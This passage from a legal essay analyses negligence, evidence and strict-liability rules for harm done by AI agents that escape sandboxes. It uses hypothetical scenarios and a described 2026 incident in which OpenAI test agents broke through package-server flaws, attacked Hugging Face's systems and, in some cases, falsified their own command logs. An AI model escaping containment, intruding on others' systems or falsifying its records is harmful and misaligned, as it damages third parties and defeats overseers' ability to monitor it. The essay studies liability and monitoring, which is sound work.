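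Not every state applies section 29, and the parties can still argue about how generally to describe the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects victims to describe the risk broadly and defendants to concentrate on the particular chain of events. Abungu notes that a US claim can fail because the harm came about through an unexpected chain, but some of the older cases the article cites show that judges have accepted very unusual ones. In one New York case from 1938, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

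### Whether the agent's use of the bug is an intervening cause

A later act can relieve a careless defendant of liability if it was independent and unexpected enough. The logistics company might argue that its mistake only created an opportunity, and that the harm came from the agent finding and using the bug.

Judges have rejected similar arguments from defendants whose job was to guard against the later act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay for it, even though the thief acted deliberately, because theft was what the decorator should have guarded against. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, too, even a criminal act does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant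 negligent. A sandbox is meant to stop an agent from getting out, so an operator that carelessly built one can hardly treat the escape as an unrelated event.

*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) is an even closer analogy. Boys from a borstal, a detention centre for young offenders, were working on an island in Poole Harbour under three officers. Seven escaped, took a yacht and damaged another moored nearby. The damaged yacht's owners alleged that the officers had gone to bed and left the boys unsupervised. The House of Lords held that, if this was true, the officers had owed the owners a duty of care. The boys' own choices did not break the chain of causation, because boys trying to leave an island were very likely to take a boat.

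Lord Diplock's speech in the same case might help an operator. He limited the Home Office's duty to people whose property lay near the place of escape and was at risk while the boys were getting away, which excluded others the boys might rob later. In New York, *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928) similarly limits the duty of care to people whom the defendant's conduct foreseeably endangers. An AI agent on the internet can reach almost any connected computer within seconds, so nearness hardly limits the duty. A court could instead use the agent's task to decide who was foreseeably at risk. The logistics company's agent was looking for a software component, so sites that distribute components were at obvious risk, and a supplier whose address appeared in the company's own code was at some risk too. The company would have a better argument that it owed no duty to someone unconnected with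 the task, such as a dentist in another country.

A more basic weakness in the operator's argument is that current US agency law treats software as a tool. The agent's use of a bug is therefore arguably part of how the operator's own equipment behaved, not the act of a separate person. In California, blaming the agent's independent decision would also conflict with the state's ban on the autonomy defence. But if a burglar broke into the company's office, moved the agent to another machine and removed its limits, a court might well blame the burglar alone. Prompt injection is less likely to shift all the blame away from the operator, because operators now know to expect it.

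None of this makes a careful operator liable. A defendant needs to argue intervening cause only if it breached a duty, and an operator that took reasonable care did not breach one.

### Abungu's argument about unpredictable agents

Developers may claim that nobody can foresee what a modern agent will do. Abungu reports that the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee and others have raised this difficulty, since it seems odd to expect a "reasonable person" to predict a system's behaviour when the people who built it cannot.

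Abungu answers that the unpredictability is largely the developer's own doing. Developers make what the article calls abstraction choices, favouring accuracy and efficiency over people's ability to understand and predict how a system works. They also deliberately give up direct control so that agents can work alone. Abungu considers it unfair for developers to escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability that results from these decisions.

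The article's main proposal concerns duty. US courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty, whether it breached that duty and whether the breach was closely enough connected with the injury. A judge decides the first question and a jury usually decides the other two. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but most states do. Most courts in those states look closely at the particular injury or risk. A judge who asked whether anyone could have foreseen this agent using this flaw might therefore dismiss the case before a jury heard it.

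Abungu would have judges ask a broader question at that stage and treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended), malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the details when deciding breach and causation, which would keep liability from becoming unlimited.

The argument is persuasive about fairness but incomplete. Abungu accepts that researchers still cannot explain the inner workings of large models, despite some progress. A developer could say that it could not have built an equally capable agent that people could understand, so its choice was whether to build the agent at all. Courts are reluctant to call such a choice careless. But a developer that knows its agent is unpredictable can contain it more strictly, and a court can ask whether the developer did so.

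The argument also only partly fits a software bug. The developer's choices may explain why the agent tried an unexpected route, but the bug in the package server was somebody else's mistake. The logistics company made neither the model nor the server, although it decided how much freedom to give the agent. Abungu writes about developers and personal injury, so the proposal would help the warehouse worker who breathed in ammonia more than the supplier with spoiled food. Even the worker would have to persuade a jury that the defendant had been careless.

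### The best case for the defence

The logistics company's defence is strongest if it bought its package server from a reputable vendor, installed every update and had no way to learn of the flaw. Suppose it also ran the agent's container inside a virtual machine, gave the agent a narrow credential that expired each day, and limited the server to the two outside sites it needed. An engineer saw the alert and shut everything down in 25 minutes, but the agent had taken only ten minutes to wipe a stranger's server.

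English law supports a buyer's reliance on a good supplier. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a metal chip flew off a tool and injured a worker's eye. The manufacturer had carelessly made the steel too hard, but the employer had bought the tool from a reputable source and could not have discovered the defect by reasonable inspection. The House of Lords held the employer not liable. Parliament later changed the rule for employees hurt by defective equipment, but not for strangers.

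If the company can prove all this, it should win the negligence claim. The victim would need to name a precaution that was worth its cost and would probably have worked, and there may not be one. The best candidate is a second control on the package server's own traffic, since the server was the only component that could reach both the agent and the internet. The vendor's good reputation would be a weak defense against that argument, because a reputable product can still contain flaws and a sensible operator plans for the failure of any component on which everything else depends.

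### Four versions of the logistics company's escape

The likely result depends on the type of flaw and the type of agent. In each version, the agent gets out through the package server, enters the supplier's computers and overwrites the cooling software, causing food to spoil. Negligence law covers the loss because spoiled food is property damage. The results are predictions, because no known ruling has decided such a case.

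If the vendor had announced a critical flaw and released a patch six weeks before the escape, the company would probably be liable for not installing it. Liability would be much less certain if the patch had come out two days before. A careful company may need time to test an update, because a bad one can stop the business. A court would consider how serious the vendor had said the flaw was, whether attackers were already using it, and whether the company could have disconnected the server in the meantime. The company might also avoid liability by proving, with more than speculation, that the agent would have got out through another flaw that nobody knew about.

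The supplier's case is stronger if the agent got out through a wrong setting rather than a hidden flaw. Suppose the company's plan allowed the package server to contact only two outside sites, but an engineer mistakenly let it forward requests anywhere. Someone could have found the mistake in minutes by trying to open a forbidden website from inside the sandbox. If the engineer was careless, the company is vicariously liable even if its procedures were good. Its best argument is that a competent engineer could have made the same mistake, for example because the vendor's manual described the setting wrongly.

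The company would probably win if an ordinary coding agent working on the route planner escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, assuming the company's other layers of protection were reasonable. This prediction is less certain for an escape after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped. The label "ordinary" is also becoming less reassuring, because the general-purpose models behind coding agents can be very good at finding flaws. A company that had seen a high score for hacking in the model developer's test results would have trouble arguing that its agent was only meant to fix bugs.

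In the last version, the company chose an agent for its skill at finding flaws and told it to search the company's own systems for weaknesses. The agent finds an unknown flaw in the package server and escapes the sandbox through it. The company could not have known about this flaw, but it chose the agent to find such flaws and should have expected it to try any software within reach. If the company relied on the same sandbox as before and nobody was watching the agent, it would probably be liable. A judge could compare the case with *Hughes*, since only the precise route was unexpected.

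This prediction is less certain than those for the unrepaired flaw and the wrong setting, because it requires finding an operator careless about a flaw it could not have identified. Much would depend on the company's other precautions. If it had copied the systems onto machines with no outside connection and had an engineer watch the test, but the agent still got out through an unknown flaw in the virtual machine software, a negligence claim would probably fail. The supplier would then need a claim that does not depend on carelessness.

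### Applying the steps to the Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face most resembles the version with the skilled agent. OpenAI admits that it was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and that it had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents have. It also admits that agents had used two other flaws in Artifactory in May and June, and that it resumed testing on 7 July with a rebuilt Artifactory between the agents and the internet. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI or JFrog knew of the flaw that the agents used next.

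OpenAI could defend its decision to resume by pointing to the repairs it had made first, and a jury might find them a sensible response. But agents had already broken through Artifactory twice, so OpenAI had reason to expect another attempt and to put a separate barrier between Artifactory and the internet. It could see that Artifactory was a weak safeguard without knowing where the next flaw was.

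The victim's case on monitoring may be better. The first agent reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and Hugging Face's server began disclosing its secrets early on 11 July. OpenAI therefore had about three days in which stopping the test would have prevented most of the harm, but its own alert did not come until 19 July. The victim would have to show only that a careful developer running this test would have noticed forbidden internet access within three days, not that it would have reacted within minutes. OpenAI's staff had noticed such access in May, which suggests that this was possible, though the agents may have been harder to spot in July.

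OpenAI is also likely to have trouble arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. The models were there to practise breaking into computers, and OpenAI's agents had already misused strangers' accounts on Hugging Face in May. OpenAI has not said exactly when it learned of that misuse, so a court could not assume that it knew before July. *When AI goes rogue*, a comment by the British law firm BTO, relays press descriptions of the incident as "unprecedented" because no human had directly instructed the activity. That may be true of an attack involving hundreds of cooperating agents, but the kind of harm was less surprising. OpenAI could also argue that the exposed credentials and the flaws in Hugging Face's own systems were intervening causes. These would probably affect how a court divides the loss more than whether OpenAI is liable at all, because attackers ordinarily get in through such weaknesses.

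The California Attorney General's complaint alleges more than OpenAI has admitted. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them would not decide a negligence case, since a company can be careless by disregarding a warning or by failing to notice one it should have noticed. OpenAI has admitted only that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led it to respond sooner. The complaint adds that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If the state proves this, OpenAI could not easily claim that the danger was new to it, but a general warning would not show that its sandbox was inadequate.

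The separate breakout on 19 July looks more like the Equifax breach, because agents escaped from a container through a kernel flaw that was already public. The known damage was to OpenAI's own systems, so no outsider has an obvious claim for it.

On the admitted facts, a judge would probably let a jury decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care before and during the July test. Hugging Face has indicated that it will not sue, and a claim by it could still fail because much of its loss may be purely economic. The Attorney General is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which is interference with rights shared by the public. LASST is suing under the Unfair Competition Law alone. A court could therefore decide both lawsuits without ruling on whether OpenAI was negligent.

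## Proving what went wrong inside the operator's systems

A jury could judge how careful OpenAI was in July largely because OpenAI published what its staff saw and when. Most victims will know far less. The supplier knows when somebody or something overwrote its cooling software, and its logs may show where the connection came from. It doesn't know whether the logistics company had updated its package server, what the agent's credential gave access to, or whether anyone read the alert. The company knows all this, yet the supplier must prove that the company was probably careless.

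In a US lawsuit, the supplier can demand documents and question the company's staff under oath before trial, a stage called discovery. But a federal judge will dismiss a complaint at the outset unless the alleged facts make carelessness plausible, and the supplier may know only that an agent appeared on its servers. A supplier that reaches discovery still needs an expert to interpret the logs. Ramakrishnan points out that many people with the right knowledge used to work for AI developers, may still hold shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

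### When the accident is evidence of carelessness

A barrel of flour fell from an upper window of a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool and knocked down a passer-by named Byrne. He remembered nothing, and no witness could explain what had gone wrong inside. The trial judge rejected his claim for lack of evidence, but in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863) the Court of Exchequer awarded him £50. Chief Baron Pollock thought a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and that it would be preposterous to make the victim call witnesses from the warehouse to prove it.

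Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". US courts traditionally apply it on three conditions:

1. The accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen unless someone was careless.
2. The defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it.
3. The claimant did not cause it.

English courts apply much the same test. In most US states the rule allows but does not require a jury to infer carelessness. In California the defendant must produce some evidence in reply, and the jury then weighs both sides.

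A good explanation can defeat the inference of negligence. In *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), a coach in Hong Kong crossed the central reservation and hit a bus. The driver explained that a car had cut in front of him and that he had braked and skidded. The Privy Council accepted this and held that he had not been negligent. An operator's equivalent explanation would be that its agent had used a flaw nobody knew about.

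### Whether an escape meets the conditions

The judges in *Byrne* knew enough about barrels to be confident that careful handling keeps them from falling out of warehouses, but nobody has comparable experience of sandboxes. Even if agents rarely escape from sandboxes, that does not show that carelessness is the likely cause when one does, because careful operators may also have rare escapes and may greatly outnumber careless ones.

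Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 operators are careful and 100 are careless. Each careful operator has a 1% chance of an escape in a year, and each careless one a 5% chance. On average, nine escapes a year will come from careful operators and five from careless ones. Carelessness makes an escape five times as likely, but only 36% of escapes involve a careless operator. If a careless operator's chance were 20%, the share would rise to 69%, and it would be reasonable to infer carelessness from an escape. Courts have no reliable figures for any of this, though most states let experts testify about how such accidents usually happen.

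The escapes of 2026 do not show whether escapes usually involve carelessness either, because agents used unknown flaws, a publicly known flaw and badly managed credentials. A victim could describe the accident more narrowly, as an escape through a flaw whose patch had been available for six weeks. That kind of escape usually involves carelessness, but a victim who can prove the cause already has direct evidence and hardly needs the rule.

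The length of the intrusion may be better evidence of the operator's carelessness than the agent's escape. The supplier can often show from its own logs that the agent was in its systems for five days. An expert could then testify that a careful operator would ordinarily have noticed within a day.

Exclusive control is also difficult to show when a vendor wrote the software that failed. In *Escola v Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The bottler no longer had the bottle and had not made the glass, but the California Supreme Court still allowed the jury to infer negligence. The court had evidence that the test for new bottles was almost infallible, and it said that a bottler with no practicable way to test used bottles should not refill them.

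No test for software flaws is nearly as good. If the package server had a hidden flaw, the vendor's carelessness may explain the escape just as well as the logistics company's, or neither may have been careless. The supplier could adapt the court's point about used bottles and argue that a company unable to test its package server should not have made it the only barrier. The supplier would then be identifying a specific missing precaution, so the argument belongs in an ordinary negligence claim.

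A victim might sue the operator and the vendor together and ask both to explain what went wrong. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the same court allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who were in charge of him. But they shared the care of one unconscious patient, whereas a software vendor has usually never heard of the operator's victim, so a judge would have to extend the case a long way.

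### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan thinks exclusive control does little to identify negligent AI developers. He prefers the version in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which depends on whether such accidents ordinarily result from the negligence of a class of people or companies that includes the defendant. He would make this more specific by borrowing from product liability, where claimants in many states can use a product's clear malfunction as evidence that it was defective, without identifying the defect.

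Under the proposed rule, a claimant who proved that a model had malfunctioned could take the case to a jury, which could find the developer negligent without further evidence of breach. Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could also combine. One covers behaviour that would be a serious and harmful legal wrong, such as a crime, if a human did it. The other covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by the user or third parties. He also mentions a stronger version in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had probably taken reasonable care.

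He reasons that an egregious malfunction is itself strong evidence of negligence, because the developer either missed a serious risk that some precaution would have revealed or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

That reasoning fits a released chatbot that encourages a user's suicide better than it fits OpenAI's test. The agents' attack on Hugging Face would count as a malfunction under either definition. But developers run tests partly to discover dangerous behaviour before release, so the behaviour alone is weak evidence that OpenAI had tested too little. A jury could more reasonably infer that OpenAI's sandbox was inadequate. The reasoning fits the logistics company even less well, because the company neither trained the model nor decided to release it.

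Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives a simpler example in the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. She says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without detailed access to the underlying data. Traffic law requires drivers to stop at a red light, so a bystander can see the violation. A victim can also see that an agent entered a forbidden server, but not whether the operator could reasonably have prevented it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence is harder to prove while norms for AI safety are still emerging.

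Critics can object that such inferences bring negligence close to strict liability. Suppose the logistics company is at its most careful: it runs the agent in a virtual machine, gives it a credential that expires daily and has an engineer who stops it within 25 minutes. Under ordinary negligence law, a judge could end the case if the supplier could not identify a worthwhile precaution that the company failed to take. A malfunction rule that covered operators would instead send the case to a jury that knew the agent had broken into a stranger's computers. The company might settle even though it had done nothing wrong.

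Ramakrishnan concedes that his rule would move negligence somewhat closer to strict liability. It might also give claimants less reason to investigate how developers make decisions, and such investigations sometimes prompt regulators to act. He replies that it is unfair to make a victim with a strong claim pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Victims would still have reason to investigate because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. He adds that a developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful. His reply is reasonable for the weaker version of the rule, but under the stronger version a careful defendant with poor records would lose.

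### The records that decide a case

Whether or not courts adopt such a rule, the operator's records will usually be the most important evidence.

| Record | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | What task the agent had, and whether anyone had forbidden the harmful step |
| Tool calls and their results | How the agent got out, what it did and in what order |
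| Approvals | Who approved a step, what that person could see and how long they took |
| Credentials and permissions | What the agent could reach at the time, and whether it needed that access |
| Software versions and settings | Whether the operator had installed an available patch or left a route open |
| Alerts, with the times they went out and somebody read them | When the operator could have stopped the agent |

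The supplier's claim for its spoiled food may depend on the times in the alert log. If the log recorded only the date, both sides would have to guess the times.

Yao would require whichever developer or operator controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions, the state of the system, and the results of any checks on whether the agent was still pursuing its task. One way to make changes detectable is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone later changes an entry, its code will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Somebody with full control of the log could recalculate every code, so the operator should keep a copy elsewhere.

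A tamper-evident log reveals later changes but cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. Some of OpenAI's agents made their records show a different command from the one they had run, and such a log would have preserved the false version. An investigator would need an independent record for comparison, such as the firewall's log of network connections.

Evidence is often scattered across several records rather than kept in a single log. In the case of the coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer, Yao expects that a court would have to piece events together from configuration files, scheduled tasks, comments, drafts and publication times.

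### Missing and destroyed logs

The law has long penalised people who withhold evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

Modern US federal courts are more cautious about electronic records. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a party must take reasonable steps to preserve them once it should anticipate a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses logs that the claimant can't obtain elsewhere, the judge may order measures to make up for the disadvantage. But the judge may tell the jury to presume the logs were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. The logistics company would probably avoid that presumption if its system automatically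 erased logs after 30 days and nobody had thought to turn this off.

Rule 37(e) does not help a victim if the operator never made a log. The English case *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010) is more useful. A ship's employee claimed that noise had damaged his hearing, but his employer had failed in its duty to measure the noise, so there were no readings. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose own breach of duty deprives the claimant of evidence risks adverse findings. To rely on *Keefe*, a victim of an AI agent would first have to show that the operator had a duty to keep a log.

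Yao would go further. If logs were missing, selective or self-serving, a court could infer facts against the party that controlled the logging, or require that party to disprove the claim. It could also treat the poor logging as evidence that the system's design was defective. The likely defendant usually decides what to log, and this approach would remove its incentive to record as little as possible. But a florist whose agent only drafts e-mails should not lose a case for lack of detailed forensic records, so the penalty for poor logging should depend on how dangerous the agent's access was.

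### The states' demands on OpenAI

On 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of material (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). These include records of the intrusion and its discovery, the notes that agents left, material on earlier unauthorised access by OpenAI's models, and the rules for safe testing. The attorneys general warned that if litigation follows, a court could penalise OpenAI for failing to preserve evidence.

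One category covers concerns, complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards, including more human monitoring. This category may be the most valuable for a negligence claim. If an engineer recommended a particular safeguard in June and a manager rejected it, for example, the claimant could identify a specific precaution, show that OpenAI had considered it, and perhaps show why OpenAI refused it. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing.

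After the letter arrived, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not anticipated legal action, but the letter did not compel the company to hand anything over. Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand, which it announced on 24 August in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena contains sixteen requests and relies on the state's consumer protection law, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Alabama also requested information about all the damage the attack caused.

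IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California served its own subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), which cites NBC News. If so, a victim relying on OpenAI's published accounts would miss about two thirds of the incidents. In a statement carried by Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri called the company's effort to understand and address such behaviour extensive and transparent.

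Private victims do not automatically get the states' files, but they can request the same documents in their own lawsuits. The preservation demands make it more likely that those documents will still exist.

### Later repairs and published reports

US law generally bars using later repairs to prove earlier carelessness (Federal Rule of Evidence 407; California Evidence Code section 1151). Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that a jury would treat it as an admission of carelessness. A repair is also weak evidence of carelessness, since people learn from accidents they could not have foreseen. English law has no equivalent ban, but an English judge would not treat a repair as an admission of negligence.

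The date of each repair matters because the federal rule covers only measures taken after the harm in question. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and removed the shared credential from new tasks between 5 and 7 July, before its agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face could therefore use those repairs to show what OpenAI already knew, and OpenAI could use them to show that it had responded.

In *Prentiss & Carlisle v Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that Rule 407, which limits the use of later repairs as evidence of fault, did not exclude a manufacturer's own analysis of a fire in a timber harvester. A claimant could probably use OpenAI's admission that on-call staff let the June test continue after an alert. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. That estimate is harder to classify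 because it describes the effect of a later repair, and a judge might exclude it while admitting the facts of the incident.

US hearsay rules, which limit the use of out-of-court statements to prove what they assert, also affect these reports. A claimant may generally use OpenAI's own statements against it. The outside review by Wijk and colleagues is not OpenAI's statement, so Wijk and colleagues might have to testify.

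Companies sometimes try to keep internal investigations confidential by having lawyers commission them. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a hacker's theft of customer data. The bank's lawyers had directed the work, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. An operator could face the same kind of order if it needs to know how its agent escaped in order to repair its systems.

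### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help with proof. It applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and only individuals may claim under it. The claimant must prove that the product was defective but need not prove that its maker was careless.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which could help a claimant faced with millions of lines of logs.

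Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but requires the court to presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction causes the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

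If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, the claimant may still find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure. The court must then presume either or both, if the claimant shows that each one presumed is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

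The presumption for an obvious malfunction resembles Ramakrishnan's rule, and the one for failure to disclose resembles Yao's treatment of missing logs. Suppose a coding agent on sale in the EU deletes a customer's family photographs while renaming a folder. The customer could rely on the malfunction without explaining how the model works. If the developer withheld logs the court had ordered it to disclose, the court would presume a defect for that reason too.

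These provisions do not help someone who sues an operator for negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that included disclosure duties and presumptions for claims based on fault in the use of AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A victim who accuses the logistics company of configuring its sandbox carelessly would therefore depend on national rules of evidence, which differ between EU countries.

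## Liability without proof of carelessness

A victim who cannot prove carelessness may still win under a rule that does not require such proof. Courts have long made people pay for harm from escaped water, wild animals and explosions, even when they had taken every reasonable precaution. These rules fit an ordinary coding agent badly but come closer to fitting a test of an agent's hacking skill. California and Florida have instead sued OpenAI for public nuisance, a claim that depends partly on how careful the company was.

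### The reservoir above the coal mine

Around 1860 the mill owner John Rylands built a reservoir in Lancashire to supply his steam engines. His contractors found five blocked mine shafts in its bed. Rylands did not know that the shafts were poorly filled or that they connected to a neighbouring mine worked by Thomas Fletcher. Water burst through the shafts and flooded the mine, and Fletcher closed it after a second flood in 1861.

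In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made Rylands pay, although he had not been careless himself. The Lords approved Mr Justice Blackburn's rule, stated in a lower court, that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it there "at his peril". Lord Cairns added that the rule applies only when the use of the land is "non-natural". UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) points out that two bursts at municipal reservoirs had recently killed more than 300 people, which may help explain the judges' severity.

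The House of Lords narrowed the rule in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). A tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent for years, and the solvent seeped through the ground and polluted a borehole more than a mile away. The court held the tannery not liable because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that kind of damage. A defendant can therefore be liable without carelessness, but only for a type of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

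In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a council's water pipe supplying a block of flats leaked unnoticed and an embankment collapsed. A gas company spent about £94,000 protecting its exposed main, but the Lords refused its claim. Lord Bingham would apply the rule only if the defendant's use of the land was extraordinary and the defendant should have recognised that an escape, however unlikely it seemed, would be exceptionally dangerous. The claimant must also have an interest in the affected land, and cannot recover for personal injury.

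Even within these limits, a defendant is not liable if an act of God caused the harm, meaning a natural event so extreme that nobody could have guarded against it. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), exceptional rain burst the banks of a landowner's ornamental lakes and the water swept away four bridges, but she was not liable. The same is true if a stranger's unforeseeable act caused the harm. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the tap running, and the Privy Council held that the building's occupier was not liable for the flood below.

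Australia no longer treats the rule in *Rylands* as a separate ground of liability. The High Court absorbed it into negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), where a contractor's welding set fire to insulation in a cold store and the fire destroyed another company's frozen vegetables. The court still held the port authority liable, because anyone who brings a dangerous activity onto their premises must ensure that reasonable care is taken and cannot discharge that duty by hiring a contractor. In Australia, an operator could therefore be liable if a contractor carelessly built or ran its sandbox, but not if everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

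### Whether an agent escapes as water does

According to the UK Human Rights Blog, an escaped agent that can conspire with others is certainly likely to do mischief. The spoiled-food claim against the hypothetical logistics company would still probably fail, because an ordinary business that uses an agent to repair its software is doing nothing extraordinary. OpenAI's July test is a better candidate for this kind of liability. Few organisations run thousands of agents against software without the safeguards their customers' agents have. The danger if those agents got out was plainly high, and the kind of harm was foreseeable.

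The word "escape" creates a difficulty even for that test. In *Stannard v Gore* (2012), a fire started in a tyre business and spread to the building next door. The English Court of Appeal refused to apply *Rylands*, partly because the fire had escaped but the tyres had not. OpenAI's models arguably did not escape either, because they were running on OpenAI's computers while they attacked Hugging Face. A claimant could answer that the harmful code the agents sent did escape. No English court has decided whether code crossing a network counts as an escape.

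The requirement of an interest in land would exclude more victims. The supplier has a warehouse and could claim for its damaged cooling system, but the worker who breathed in ammonia could not use the rule. The Modal customer whose rented container the agents took over probably could not use it either, because the agents did not interfere with any land it held.

An unknown software flaw would not be an act of God, because people write software. The operator also could not easily call its agent a stranger, since the agent is the thing it was supposed to contain. An outsider who planted instructions in a web page would be a stranger, but the defence fails if the operator should have foreseen the interference, and this kind of attack, called prompt injection, is now familiar.

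Judges could extend the rule to fill these gaps. The UK Human Rights Blog says there is some case for doing so, because a victim may be unable to find out what went wrong inside an AI system, but it describes an extension as unlikely. Most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim, and others might count as trespass to goods, which is direct interference with someone's belongings. In 2026 the High Court found Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for infecting a critic's phones with spyware.

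That infection was deliberate, however. In *National Coal Board v Evans* (1951), a contractor's excavator damaged an underground cable that the contractor had no reason to know about. The Court of Appeal held that this was not trespass because the contractor was blameless. By the same reasoning, a victim's trespass claim would probably fail against an operator that had taken proper care.

### Wild animals and other things in a person's keeping

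If a tiger escapes because of hidden rust in a fence that a competent inspector had approved, its keeper must compensate the people it injures. The Animals Act 1971 imposes this liability in England, and section 22 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* states a similar rule for the United States. The keeper may have a defence if the victim was wholly to blame, but cannot avoid liability by showing that the fence looked sound.

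Courts decide whether an animal counts as dangerous by its species, regardless of its training. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer inside. The circus was liable even though the elephant was tame and had not meant to attack anybody. If courts treated AI agents the same way, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had behaved well in training.

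Comparing AI agents to animals is attractive because both act in ways their keepers did not choose. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal on an internet forum, would hold whoever deploys an AI model liable for its actions as if the deployer had taken them. One commenter supported the idea by citing the rule that owners of straying farm animals pay for the damage the animals do to a neighbour's land. Another objected that an AI is a machine, and that the law does not impose strict liability for machines that malfunction. The proposal's author replied that an AI is unlike a tractor, which does not break into the neighbour's shed to steal seed when told to sow a field.

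That reply shows why an agent may be more dangerous than a tractor, but it does not show that an agent belongs in a legal category made for animals. Under the US rule, an animal counts as wild only if its kind is likely to injure people unless restrained. AI agents as a class do not meet that description, since most of them write code or answer e-mails.

The US rule for domestic animals is a closer match. A dog owner who knows or has reason to know that the dog is abnormally dangerous is strictly liable if somebody is hurt as a result. By 7 July OpenAI knew that its agents had twice broken through Artifactory. But the rule covers only physical harm, and a judge would have to extend it from animals to software. The proposal also covers criminal liability, which the animal rules do not support. As a commenter observed, an owner who must pay for a dog's bite is not treated as having bitten the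 victim.

France has a rule that is not limited to animals. Article 1242 of its Civil Code makes people liable for harm caused by things in their keeping. Since the *Jand'heur* decision of 1930, about a girl hit by a lorry, keepers cannot escape liability by proving that they took care. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. In the *Franck* case (1941), the keeper of a stolen car was the thief, not the owner. An operator seems to have all three powers over its agent, unless an attacker has taken them, but it is unsettled whether software counts as a thing under this rule.

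In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Under its draft, operators could not have avoided liability by showing that they had acted diligently or that the system had acted autonomously, but *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event, would have been a defence. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. The European Commission did not adopt this approach.

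### Abnormally dangerous activities

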